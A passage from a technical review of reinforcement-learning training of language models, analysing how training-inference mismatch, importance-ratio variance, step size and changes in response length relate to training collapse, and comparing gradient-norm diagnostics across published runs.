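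- The score of a token, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, has a norm of at most $B$. The score is the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more probable.

Both programs start from the same prompt. Each new token adds at most $2\Delta$ to the difference between the probabilities they give to texts, summed over all possible texts. The bound on this difference therefore grows linearly, reaching $2t\Delta$ after $t$ tokens.

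At each position, the gradient error then has two sources. The programs disagree about the next token, which adds at most $2B\Delta$, and they have probably reached different texts by then, which adds at most $2tB\Delta$. Summing over a response of $T$ tokens gives:

$$\|\nabla J_{\text{actual}} - \nabla J\| \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(2B\Delta + 2tB\Delta\right) = B\Delta T(T+1) \le 2B\Delta T^2$$

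When responses are long, the last step nearly doubles the limit. The proof needs this looser limit because the sum treats the reward that follows a token as the same under both programs, although it depends on how each program would continue the response. Comparing the distributions of whole responses avoids this problem. These distributions differ by at most $2T\Delta$, so each of the $T$ tokens contributes an error of at most $2BT\Delta$, and the total is again $2B\Delta T^2$.

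With $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, the limit is 200 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 2,450 for one of 3,500. The surge in response length in the Qwen3 runs would therefore raise the limit about twelvefold.

### What the limit leaves open

The actual error could be far below the limit, because the proof assumes that the programs disagree as much as possible at every token and that all the errors push the weights in the same direction. Rounding errors in different directions partly cancel.

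Better proofs can also lower such limits. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) studies a related quantity, the gap between the true improvement in expected reward and the improvement that the training objective predicts. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical quadratic limit on this gap is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper derives one limit of 35.0, which grows with $T^{1.5}$, where $T$ is the response length, and another of 8.2, which grows in proportion to $T$ if the total divergence over a response stays fixed. Going from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens would raise the first limit 6.5-fold and the second 3.5-fold. The twelvefold increase may therefore partly reflect the method of proof, though these sharper results concern the objective and not its gradient.

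The quadratic limit also applies to a sum over tokens that is not divided by response length. The ideal gradient is also a sum over tokens, and its norm can reach $BT$. As a share of that maximum, the error limit is $2\Delta T$, or 0.2 at 1,000 tokens and 0.7 at 3,500. Dividing the loss by response length likewise reduces the twelvefold increase in the error limit to a 3.5-fold one. Dividing by a constant keeps the full increase in the raw gradient, but the Adam optimiser largely cancels changes in overall scale, so the share of error matters more than its absolute size.

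$T$ is the number of positions in the sum, but real responses vary in length. A strict guarantee has to set $T$ to the maximum response length, which in the Qwen3 runs was the 8,192-token limit both before and after the surge. Using the average length for $T$ is a reasonable approximation, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result.

The proof's most important gap is that it holds $\Delta$ fixed, although Zhang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that mismatch changes with the weights. If $\Delta$ grew tenfold, the limit would also grow tenfold, even if length stayed the same.

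The theorem also describes only a single update. It explains why the gradient error would jump as soon as responses lengthen, but not why accuracy would hold up for nearly 200 more steps. The paper's untested idea that the weights gradually reach a region where small errors grow would allow for a delay.

### How small errors could build up

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more specific explanation for a delay. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so without mismatch the updates average zero. But if the generation software gives some tokens slightly higher probabilities than the training software does, those tokens appear more often than the training software's probabilities predict, and the updates make them even more probable.

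For the next token after a given text, Marek and Ryabinin split the average update into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here $s$ is the token's score, $R$ is the reward or advantage, and the averages are over responses from the generation software. The drift pulls the training software's probabilities towards those of the generation software. After each update, the generation software receives the new weights and distorts those as well, so the probabilities never match and the error can compound.

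Subtracting the group's average reward only partly removes the drift. Advantages average zero over all the responses to a prompt, but their average is positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake.

To test the idea, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-0.6B on the Countdown puzzle and added a fixed random offset to the generation software's weights. With three increasingly large offsets, training with DPPO, an existing method, collapsed at about steps 160, 80 and 20. Removing the drift kept training stable even with the largest offset. This is good evidence that drift causes collapse when mismatch is severe. However, they deliberately made the mismatch severe and used short responses so that runs would fail within a few hundred steps. They did not test the effect of length.

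Compounding would produce a delay. A mismatch that grew by 3 per cent per step would be about 270 times its original size after 190 steps, and about half of that growth would occur in the last 23 steps. A length surge could start or speed up this process, because drift acts at every token and longer responses have more tokens. If so, a sensitive per-token measure should show the mismatch rising soon after the surge, well before accuracy falls.

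### Variance in whole-response ratios

Long responses cause a different problem for training code that tries to correct the mismatch. The exact correction multiplies each response's contribution by its importance ratio:

$$\rho(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Li and Liu (2025) show why this removes the bias. The generation software produces response $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)$, which cancels the denominator of the ratio and leaves an average under the training software's probabilities.

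The cost is variance. Each factor in the product averages 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ between the two programs' next-token probabilities. If $\chi^2$ is the same at every token, the variances compound:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho) = (1+\chi^2)^T - 1$$

With $\chi^2 = 0.0001$, lengthening a response from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens raises the variance from 0.11 to 0.42. With $\chi^2 = 0.001$, the same increase raises it from 1.7 to 32. The growth therefore does little harm while $\chi^2 T$ is well below 1, but soon becomes severe as $\chi^2 T$ rises further. Correcting each token separately avoids the long product, but Li and Liu calculate that it leaves a bias of order $T^2\Delta$ because it does not correct for the different texts that the programs reach.

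In practice, a few tokens can account for most of the variance. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio for a single token as:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}} = 1 + (1-p)\left(e^{\varepsilon}-1\right)$$

Here $p$ is the training software's probability for the token, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the log-odds that the two programs give it. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^\varepsilon$ averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few extreme tokens dominated that average. Exact per-token correction raised the theoretical limit on the gradient's squared error more than twentyfold. A dense model had no such extreme tokens. Longer responses are more likely to contain an extreme token. If one token in 10,000 is extreme, about 10 per cent of 1,000-token responses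 and 30 per cent of 3,500-token responses contain at least one.

None of this can explain the collapse of Zhang and colleagues' baseline, which did not use a ratio to correct for mismatch. The ordinary gradient also becomes noisier with length, but more slowly. Without mismatch, the scores of successive tokens are uncorrelated, so the limit on the variance of their sum grows in proportion to $T$ and the typical size of the noise grows with $\sqrt{T}$. Going from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens would raise the noise by a factor of 1.9. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes collapse in long tasks to "exploding gradient variance". A surge in length of this size would make the variance explode only if each token's contribution also grew.

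### Collapse from mismatch alone

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides the best evidence that small disagreements between the generation engine and the training software can destroy a run. It compares training with and without this mismatch. Its generation engine, VeXact, agrees exactly with the training software because it uses the same model code and GPU routines and fixes the order of the arithmetic.

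The cleanest comparison trained the 30-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and does not clip importance ratios. The run that deteriorated and the one that kept improving differed only in their generation software, so the mismatch caused the failure.

In the GRPO comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, reward in the run with ordinary software fell early, partly recovered, then dropped almost to zero soon after step 1,665. With VeXact, reward stayed near 0.93. Two standard estimates of how far each update moved the model's probabilities were similar in both runs during the first 700 steps, even though the run with ordinary software was already failing.

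The mismatch was already distorting the updates, and it affected tokens with negative advantages more than those with positive ones. In a separate check on easy mathematics problems, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved the wrong way in the first ten steps (for example, falling when the advantage was positive), whereas none did with VeXact.

These experiments show that mismatch can cause collapse, but longer responses can contribute in this way only if they increase the mismatch. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, examined this without training the model. They sampled responses of up to 32,000 tokens from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to each whole response. The programs disagreed more about longer responses when they used the BF16 number format. Switching to the more precise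 FP16 format made the disagreement about 24 times smaller.

This confirms that disagreements accumulate along a response. It does not show that individual tokens in long responses are worse, because the measure is a sum over tokens.

### A step size that is no longer safe

Longer responses could also destabilise training even when the two programs agree perfectly. The gradient gives the best direction only for a small step, and a larger step can overshoot. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, work out how the largest safe step depends on response length and on the success rate $J$, the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly.

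They start from the difference between the average score of correct responses and the average score of wrong ones, which they call the Gradient Gap. Let $a$ be the component of this gap along the direction of the update, and let $\eta$ be the distance that the weights move. Leaving out a term for the curvature of the token scores, an update changes the log-odds of success by at least:

$$a\,\eta - \frac{B^2 T}{1-J}\,\eta^2$$

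The first term is the expected gain and the second is the possible damage from overshooting. The result is certain to be positive only if:

$$\eta < \frac{a\,(1-J)}{B^2 T}$$

If $a$ stays the same, lengthening responses from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens cuts the safe step to 29 per cent of its earlier size. If the success rate also rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the safe step falls to 11 per cent. A learning rate that worked at training step 50 could therefore be too high at training step 200. However, $a$ comes from sums over tokens and may grow with length, which would offset part of the reduction.

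Exceeding this threshold does not guarantee failure, but Suk and Duan prove that failure is possible. They construct a case in which every update points in a good direction, but the steps are so large that the success rate falls each time and approaches zero. The dangerous step size in this case shrinks as responses lengthen, but does not depend on the success rate. Suk and Duan instead connect the success rate to training that stalls below 100 per cent accuracy without collapsing.

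The theory also suggests that the choice of loss affects stability. GRPO divides by response length, so its steps shrink as responses grow, as they must to stay below the threshold, while those of Dr. GRPO do not. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes its steps too large as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Relative to the threshold, they are three times as large at a success rate of 90 per cent as at 50 per cent. This comparison assumes that the optimiser applies the raw gradient. Adam rescales the gradient, so dividing by length probably offers less protection in real runs.

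Suk and Duan trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three datasets and found the predicted relation between accuracy and accumulated alignment with the Gradient Gap. They did not vary response length or the learning rate to locate the threshold, so this part of the theory remains untested on language models.

An oversized step cannot fully explain the failures in the VeXact comparisons either, because the stable runs used the same learning rate. The two mechanisms could still work together, since an error in the gradient turns the update away from the Gradient Gap, which lowers $a$ and therefore the safe step size.

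Zhang and colleagues make a more general argument about the learning rate. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $b$ the bias in the estimate, $V$ its variance and $K$ a limit on the curvature of the objective. One update with learning rate $\eta$ then improves the expected reward on average by at least:

$$\eta\,\langle g,\, g+b\rangle - \frac{K\eta^2}{2}\left(\|g+b\|^2 + V\right)$$

Reducing the learning rate tenfold makes the first term ten times smaller and the second a hundred times smaller, so training can tolerate more noise. But if the bias opposes the true gradient and is larger than it, the first term is negative at any learning rate, and a lower rate only slows the damage.

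### Length as a symptom

Changes in the weights could also produce both long responses and mismatch, without either causing the other. For example, Park and colleagues attribute early length growth to negative updates, and these updates may also make the model less certain of each token.

According to Yu and colleagues' formula, the mismatch would grow as the model became less certain, even if the numerical errors stayed the same size. If the log-odds differ by 0.1, the importance ratio moves by about 5 per cent for a token with a probability of 0.5, but by only 0.1 per cent for a token with a probability of 0.99. Repetition loops should reduce the mismatch per token, because their tokens have probabilities close to 1. Length growth could therefore come with more or less mismatch per token, depending on its cause.

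Qi and colleagues observed that in runs that later collapsed, the two programs came to disagree completely about some tokens, with one giving a probability near 1 and the other near 0. Length alone is unlikely to explain such extreme disagreement, which also suggests that the weights are involved. Qi and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimisation but did not identify it.

Mismatch between generation and training can also affect response length. In *Sparse Attention for Efficient LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2026) sped up generation by letting the model attend to only part of the preceding text, while training still used all of it. This created a large mismatch that got worse later in each response. Responses became shorter until training collapsed, which Zhou et al. attribute to noisy training signals at late positions. The mismatch appears to have caused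 the shortening, but it was nearly a hundred times what stale weights usually cause, so ordinary rounding errors may not have this effect.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training four branches from a checkpoint saved just before a length surge. Two would use ordinary generation software and two an exact engine such as VeXact. In each pair, one branch would let responses grow and the other would hold them near their earlier length with a penalty or a lower token limit.

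| Explanation | Branches that should collapse |
|---|---|
| Long responses amplify the mismatch | Only the branch with ordinary software and growing responses |
| Changes in the weights amplify the mismatch at any length | Both branches with ordinary software |
| Long responses make the step size unsafe | Both branches with growing responses |

Limiting response length also changes what the model learns, but it does so with either kind of software, so the short branch with the exact engine serves as a control. Each branch would need several random seeds. The VeXact study varied the software but did not limit response length.

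A test that takes less compute needs only saved checkpoints and stored responses. An engineer can run both programs on the same old 1,000-token responses at successive checkpoints and record the average absolute difference in log-odds per token. This is a better measure here than the importance ratio, which also changes with the model's certainty. If the difference grows, the change in weights is the cause, because the text is the same. If it stays level on these responses but is high at the late positions of new, longer ones, length is the more likely cause.

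## Runs in which length and stability part ways

In some published runs, responses grew longer but training did not collapse, while in others training collapsed without any growth. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3 runs do fit the pattern we would expect if length growth were a dependable warning, with runs usually collapsing when responses grow and surviving when they don't. In the comparison below, growth means any lasting rise in average response length, whether gradual or sudden.

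### Growth without collapse

Tang and colleagues trained Ring-Zero, their trillion-parameter model, for 2,800 steps on a first set of problems. Reward and response length rose together throughout, and both kept rising after the team switched to harder problems. After 3,600 steps of this first stage, the model scored 89.1 per cent on AIME 2024 and 83.3 per cent on AIME 2025.

Much of the growth in response length was deliberate, since Tang and colleagues used a token-level loss and doubled the token limit every 800 steps. An alarm that compared response lengths in each batch with those in the first few would probably have gone off early and stayed on for most of a successful run.

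The run had several safeguards. The engineers used a KL penalty and refreshed the reference model every 400 steps. They used 32-bit precision for the operations most sensitive to rounding. They also changed the importance ratio to correct for training-inference mismatch and tested this change on their 104-billion-parameter model.

In their baseline, both probabilities in the ratio come from the generation software, even though the training software computes the gradient. The corrected version takes the numerator from the training software:

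$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\theta}(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t})}$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the weights that generated the response. Suppose the weights have not changed yet, and the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.010 while the training software gives it 0.008. The baseline ratio is 1, so the token counts in full. The corrected ratio is 0.8, which compensates for the generation software sampling the token too often.

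| Importance ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Generation software only (baseline) | Collapsed within about 800 steps |
| Baseline with IcePop, which adds thresholds on the ratio | Lasted longer, then failed near step 2,700 |
| Training software over generation software | Stable throughout |

In the baseline run, the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities grew sharply, entropy dropped to zero and the reward collapsed. With the full correction, the gap stayed near zero and the reward kept rising. In another experiment, removing the KL penalty also led to a growing gap and a collapse, so the corrected ratio may not be enough by itself.

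Tang and colleagues nevertheless blame extreme length for widening the gap until training collapses. The gap became much smaller after they fine-tuned the base model on shortened responses, but fine-tuning also changed the model's weights, so the result cannot show whether the shorter responses or the new weights mattered. The comparison of importance ratios does not settle the question either, because their account of it covers the gap, entropy and reward, but not response length.

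Their comparison of four algorithms better supports the link between fast length growth and instability. On the 104-billion-parameter model, DAPO and CISPO (a loss that caps importance ratios but keeps every token in the update) increased response length and reward faster than GRPO did, but were less stable. CISPO was the most prone to failure. GSPO barely lengthened responses and kept entropy high. Tang and colleagues attribute both the fast learning and the instability to the extra weight that DAPO and CISPO give to improbable tokens. If they are right, fast length growth can indicate that an algorithm is risky without causing the instability.

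Ring-Zero's first stage shows that length growth is a much weaker warning of instability in a run that has been corrected for mismatch. Because its engineers had made that correction, the result is compatible with the idea that long responses do harm by amplifying mismatch. An engineer who applies a length threshold from an uncorrected run to a corrected one should expect false alarms.

### Collapse without growth

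Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RPO*, propose saving compute by starting each rollout from part of an earlier correct response. For comparison, they trained two distilled reasoning models with plain GRPO, using about 7,000 problems, four passes through the data and a batch size of 18. Response length collapsed around iteration 200. By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks had fallen from 43.4 to 34.8 per cent.

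The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 65.6 to 63.7 per cent, too little to call a collapse, yet its length curve would have triggered the same warning. Yi and colleagues report accuracy only before and after this training, so it is unclear whether the smaller model's responses shortened before its accuracy fell.

The small batches, or the 32 times as many updates that came with them, are a likelier cause of the damage than the limit of 4,096 tokens. That limit is tight for models that write long reasoning, so it may have contributed, but GRPO still raised the smaller model's accuracy to 49.1 per cent under the same limit with a batch size of 576. A length penalty can't explain the shortening, because these runs didn't use one.

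Explicit length penalties produce the clearest cases of collapse with shrinking responses. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and the following reward for a correct one:

$$r = 1 - 0.2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \bar{L}_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the response length, $\bar{L}_{\text{correct}}$ and $s_{\text{correct}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.8 and 1. Even this small penalty determines the whole advantage when every response to a prompt is correct, just as a tiny length bonus would.

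Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. The table compares the model before training, an earlier checkpoint from the penalised run, and a checkpoint from after that run collapsed. The averages cover five benchmarks, including AIME and the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K.

| | Before training | Earlier checkpoint | After collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 81.9% | 81.9% | 68.5% |
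| Length relative to the start | 100% | 55% | 10% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 74.1% | 71.9% | 32.1% |

Nearly halving the length had barely lowered average accuracy, so shorter responses were not harmful in themselves. Accuracy dropped later, mostly on hard problems. On GSM8K, the collapsed model used 250 tokens instead of 2,370 and lost less than a percentage point, so an engineer tracking accuracy only on easy problems would have missed the collapse.

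Dai and colleagues then applied the penalty only to the 20 per cent of prompts in each batch with the highest share of correct responses, a method they call GRPO-λ. After 100 steps, responses were about half their original length and average accuracy was 83.4 per cent. This run is a useful control because responses became much shorter in both runs, but only the first collapsed.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports similar failures with Qwen3-1.7B. In one comparison, all five runs added a bonus for short correct answers, and three also adjusted the reward for wrong answers according to their length. Four of the five collapsed within 1,200 steps, as average length on MATH-500 problems fell from about 5,600 tokens to between 600 and 1,500.

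The bonus for short correct answers is a more plausible cause of the collapses than the length term applied to wrong answers, which Lee and colleagues blame because all three runs that used it collapsed. Their evidence is weak because one of the two runs without the term also collapsed, and the run that weighted it most heavily was the last to fail. As printed, the formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, which should have worked against shortening. Dai and colleagues' run, which gave no reward for wrong answers of any length, further suggests that the bonus is the cause.

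### Growth with collapse

Apart from the Qwen3 study, the evidence for growth followed by collapse is thin. Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions in many languages using a search engine. The training reward of their baseline, adapted from an existing method called Search-R1, began to collapse at around step 160, and they also describe "uncontrolled length expansion".

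Qi and colleagues' own method did not collapse. Late in training, the failing baseline's responses were only about 14 per cent longer than those from the stable method, a gap that would be hard to use as a warning. Qi and colleagues also do not say whether the expansion began before step 160, so the baseline run does not show that growth comes first.

The two methods also differed in their rewards. The new one gives partial credit for answers that nearly match and penalises groups of similar wrong answers. Qi and colleagues credit these changes, rather than length control, with preventing the collapse. Length also needs careful definition in search training because rollouts contain retrieved passages. If the token count includes them, it can rise simply because the model searches more often.

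*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of runaway length. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about recordings, and another model judged its reasoning against a list of criteria. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, so this reward favours length. To counter this, they added a reward term that falls in proportion to response length, and they report that length then settled without "degenerate collapse and unbounded growth".

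Both parts of that phrase describe the length of the reasoning. Unbounded growth in length is a separate kind of failure, and it does not imply a lasting fall in reward and accuracy. Yu and colleagues' work is therefore good evidence that a reward can drive length up, but it is not a second case of growth followed by collapse.

### Neither growth nor collapse

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simple recipe could train small reasoning models reliably. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 4,380 steps using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, a constant learning rate and no KL penalty. Average response length fell from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 by step 1,000, then stayed there. Reward rose steadily, and average accuracy over nine benchmarks went from 37.7 to 54.9 per cent.

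Like the Qwen3-4B-Base run that collapsed, JustRL used the verl library, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and no KL penalty. It also made four updates per batch of rollouts, which should have made it less stable than the fully on-policy Qwen3 run. An obvious difference is that JustRL started from a model that already wrote long reasoning. The JustRL paper acknowledges that it is unclear which part of the recipe made training stable.

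They describe the shortening as natural because they did not penalise length, although responses truncated at the limit of about 15,000 tokens were still penalised. When they added an explicit penalty for responses close to the limit, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at about 50 per cent instead of 55, and entropy settled at less than half its usual level. Pressure towards shorter answers can therefore slow learning without causing a collapse.

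*PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) reports more repeated runs than most papers. Chung and Du trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using ordinary updates and two methods of compressing the gradient to save memory. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 18 runs. Before training, the models averaged roughly 1,100 tokens per response. After 500 updates, responses to MATH-500 problems averaged between 648 and 673 tokens for the smaller model and between 593 and 625 for the larger one.

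By the end of training, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 22 per cent to between 64 and 70 per cent for the smaller model, and from 30 per cent to between 76 and 80 per cent for the larger one, depending on the method. These runs were short, though, and might have collapsed with more training. Each update used 128 responses, compared with 1,024 per step in the Qwen3 study, so 500 updates used about a fifth as many responses as the Qwen3-4B-Base run did in its first 300 steps.

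### What the comparison supports

The table sorts the runs by how response length changed and whether training collapsed. It leaves out the audio run because length growth in that setting was not shown to end in collapse.

| | Collapse | No collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Length grew | Qwen3-4B-Base: surge near step 110, collapse near step 300 | Ring-Zero, first stage: steady growth over 3,600 steps |
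| | Multilingual search baseline: reward fell from about step 160 | |
| Length did not grow | Yi and colleagues' 1.5B model: length fell near iteration 200, accuracy down 8.6 points | Their 7B model: the same fall in length, accuracy down 1.9 points |
| | Qwen3-8B with a length penalty: accuracy fell after about 40 steps | GRPO-λ on Qwen3-8B: length halved, stable at 100 steps |
| | Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus for short answers: four of five runs | The fifth of those runs: stable at 1,200 steps |
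| | | JustRL: shorter by step 1,000, stable to step 4,380 |
| | | PocketRL: 18 runs of 500 or 700 updates |

Every cell of the table contains at least one run, so growth in response length is neither necessary for a collapse nor enough to cause one. An alarm that responds only to growth would have missed all the failures in the lower left, where runs collapsed without that growth.

The number of runs in each cell is very weak evidence of how often growth leads to collapse, because engineers who publish a successful model describe a run that didn't collapse, while researchers studying stability choose baselines that fail. Many of the entries are also not independent. The 18 PocketRL runs share their code and training problems, and the failures of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B both come from rewards designed to shorten responses. None of these experiments was designed to test length as a warning,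 so the write-ups rarely include when length changed relative to reward.

The runs in the table also test a weaker claim than the one in the Qwen3 study. Zhang and colleagues warn about average length tripling within a few steps, whereas Ring-Zero's responses grew steadily over thousands of steps. R1-Zero's length jumped suddenly without a collapse, but the jump followed a change in the token limit. None of the runs is a clean counterexample, which would be a stable run in which length surged while the settings stayed the same.

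Whether length rises or falls probably depends more on the starting model than on whether the run is stable. Qwen3-4B-Base and Ring-Zero began as base models that wrote short answers, while most of the models in the lower half of the table already wrote long reasoning that could be shortened. JustRL and the smaller run by Yi and colleagues started from the same distilled model, and responses became much shorter in both, but JustRL improved for more than 4,000 steps while the other run lost a fifth of its accuracy.

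### Abrupt change in either direction

Response length fell in every run in the lower half of the table, including the stable ones, so an alarm triggered by any change in length would be useless. The speed of the change is a more promising warning sign.

Lee and colleagues' two runs without a length term for wrong answers are the best test, because they used the same recipe with different random seeds. The table gives average tokens and accuracy on MATH-500. Before training, the model averaged 5,553 tokens and scored 88.8 per cent.

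| Step | Stable run: tokens | Stable run: accuracy | Collapsed run: tokens | Collapsed run: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,142 | 86.2% | 4,753 | 87.8% |
| 400 | 4,678 | 88.6% | 2,778 | 87.8% |
| 600 | 3,937 | 88.0% | 1,634 | 80.6% |
| 800 | 2,977 | 87.0% | 970 | 67.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,571 | 87.8% | 984 | 55.8% |
| 1,200 | 2,255 | 84.4% | 591 | 59.6% |

The collapsed run at step 400 and the stable run at step 800 had nearly the same response length and accuracy, so neither measure would have distinguished them. But responses in the collapsed run had shortened by 42 per cent over the previous 200 steps, while those in the stable run had shortened by only 24 per cent, the fastest fall in that run. The stable run may still have been moving towards the same failure more slowly, since its accuracy was lowest at the final measurement.

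An alarm for a fall in response length of more than a third within 200 steps would have gone off in all four collapsed runs and not in the stable one. It would have gone off at step 400 in two of the collapsed runs, when accuracy was still 87.8 per cent, and at steps 600 and 800 in the other two, after accuracy had already dropped by about 4 and 5 points. Measurements every 200 steps are too sparse to give a more exact lead time.

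This result is weaker than it looks, because the threshold of a third comes from the same five runs it separates and needs testing on others. Lee and colleagues also define collapse partly by responses becoming very short, which guarantees some connection between shortening and collapse. Finally, these runs rewarded brevity, and shortening might mean something else under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

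The stable runs could easily produce false alarms. JustRL's responses shortened by roughly 40 per cent over 1,000 steps. A steady decline would be about 10 per cent per 200 steps, well below the threshold, but a steeper early decline could have exceeded it. PocketRL's responses shortened by between 39 and 46 per cent in 500 updates, so all 18 runs could have triggered the same alarm if most of the shortening came early.

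The evidence still favors an alarm that responds to both rises and falls in length over one that responds only to rises. It would cover the Qwen3 surge, the failures under length penalties and the fall in Yi and colleagues' smaller model, although it would also flag their larger model, which lost little accuracy. Because shortening reduces accuracy on hard problems first, an engineer who sees length fall suddenly should check accuracy on those problems before concluding that the model has merely become more concise.

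## Gradient-based diagnostics compared with length

A warning based on the gradient should be closer to the cause of a collapse than one based on response length, because the gradient determines how training on the generated text will change the weights. In practice, however, the gradient norm is hard to interpret because it mixes several quantities and depends on response length.

### What the gradient norm combines

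The gradient that the software computes at each step is an estimate with two kinds of error:

$$\hat g = g + b + \xi$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $b$ is the bias, such as the effect of training-inference mismatch, and $\xi$ is the random error from sampling and rounding. The squared norm is then, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g+b\|^2 + V$$

$V$ is the variance of the random error, summed over all the weights. If $\|g+b\|$ is 0.1 and the random error has a typical size of 0.3, the measured norm is about 0.32. Halving $\|g+b\|$ would lower the norm only to 0.30, while doubling the random error would raise it to 0.61. A run with these proportions could lose most of its learning signal without any visible change in the norm.

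Accuracy also affects the gradient norm. With 0/1 rewards and no division by the standard deviation, the typical size of an advantage is 0.5 when half of a group's responses are correct, but 0.3 when 90 per cent are. The norm can therefore fall by about 40 per cent only because the model has improved. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this effect.

Most training code caps the gradient norm, often at 1, by scaling down any larger gradient. If the dashboard shows the norm after this step, norms of 1.5 and 50 both appear as 1, and the plot stays flat even when gradients explode. PyTorch's standard clipping function returns the norm from before the cap, so logging it takes no extra computation. When the optimiser makes several updates per batch of rollouts, the log should keep the norm of each one, because later updates use staler data and an average can hide a spike in their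 norms.

The cap limits the gradient's size but does not correct its direction. If one bad response raises the norm to 50, the scaled gradient still points almost entirely in that response's direction, and the rest of the batch has a fiftieth of its usual weight. The share of updates that reach the cap is therefore also worth logging.

### How longer responses change its scale

A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens. The norm of that sum grows with the square root of length if the token scores are unrelated, and in direct proportion to length if they point in the same direction, as in a repetition loop. The divisor that the loss applies to this sum determines whether the logged norm rises or falls as responses lengthen. The table shows the effect of lengthening every response from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens while the size of each token's score stays the same.

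| The loss divides by | Norm if token scores are unrelated | Norm if token scores align |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's own length | 0.53 times as large | Unchanged |
| The number of tokens in the batch | 0.53 times as large | Unchanged |
| A constant | 1.9 times as large | 3.5 times as large |

With a constant divisor, a length surge alone can double or triple the gradient norm, so simultaneous alarms on length and gradient norm may both be due to the surge. With either of the other divisors, longer responses should lower the norm or leave it unchanged. A norm that rises during a length surge is then more worrying, because something other than length must be increasing it.

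*VL Norm* (2025) describes the same trade-off as one between bias and variance. It finds that dividing by length, as GRPO and DAPO do, biases the gradient estimate, while Dr. GRPO's constant divisor gives an unbiased estimate with high variance. It proposes an unbiased way of combining responses that minimises the variance. The gradient norm has a different typical range under each method, so a threshold from a run that uses one method may be meaningless in a run that uses another.

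The middle row of the table applies only if all responses lengthen together. If only a few do, a loss that divides by the number of tokens in the batch gives them more weight. For example, if 95 per cent of responses take 800 tokens and 5 per cent take 16,000, the long ones contain 51 per cent of the tokens. About half of the update then depends on 5 per cent of the responses, which makes the gradient noisier even though the divisor has grown.

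Length and the gradient norm can also move in opposite directions. In *GHPO*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO and with a variant that adds part of a worked solution to the prompt when every response in a group is wrong. The variant was more accurate and produced longer responses late in training, but its gradient norm was smaller throughout. They interpret the smaller norm as a sign of more stable training.

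Both methods divided the loss by response length, so longer responses may explain some of the difference in gradient norm late in training, but not all of it, because the norm with hints was already smaller before the lengths diverged. The hints also changed which groups contributed to the update. Ordinary GRPO still improved the model in these experiments, so its larger norm was not a sign of imminent collapse.

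### Estimating the noise by splitting the batch

Comparing gradients from two halves of a batch separates the random error from the rest. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients from the two halves, with different prompts in each. The full gradient is their average, and its squared norm divides exactly into two terms:

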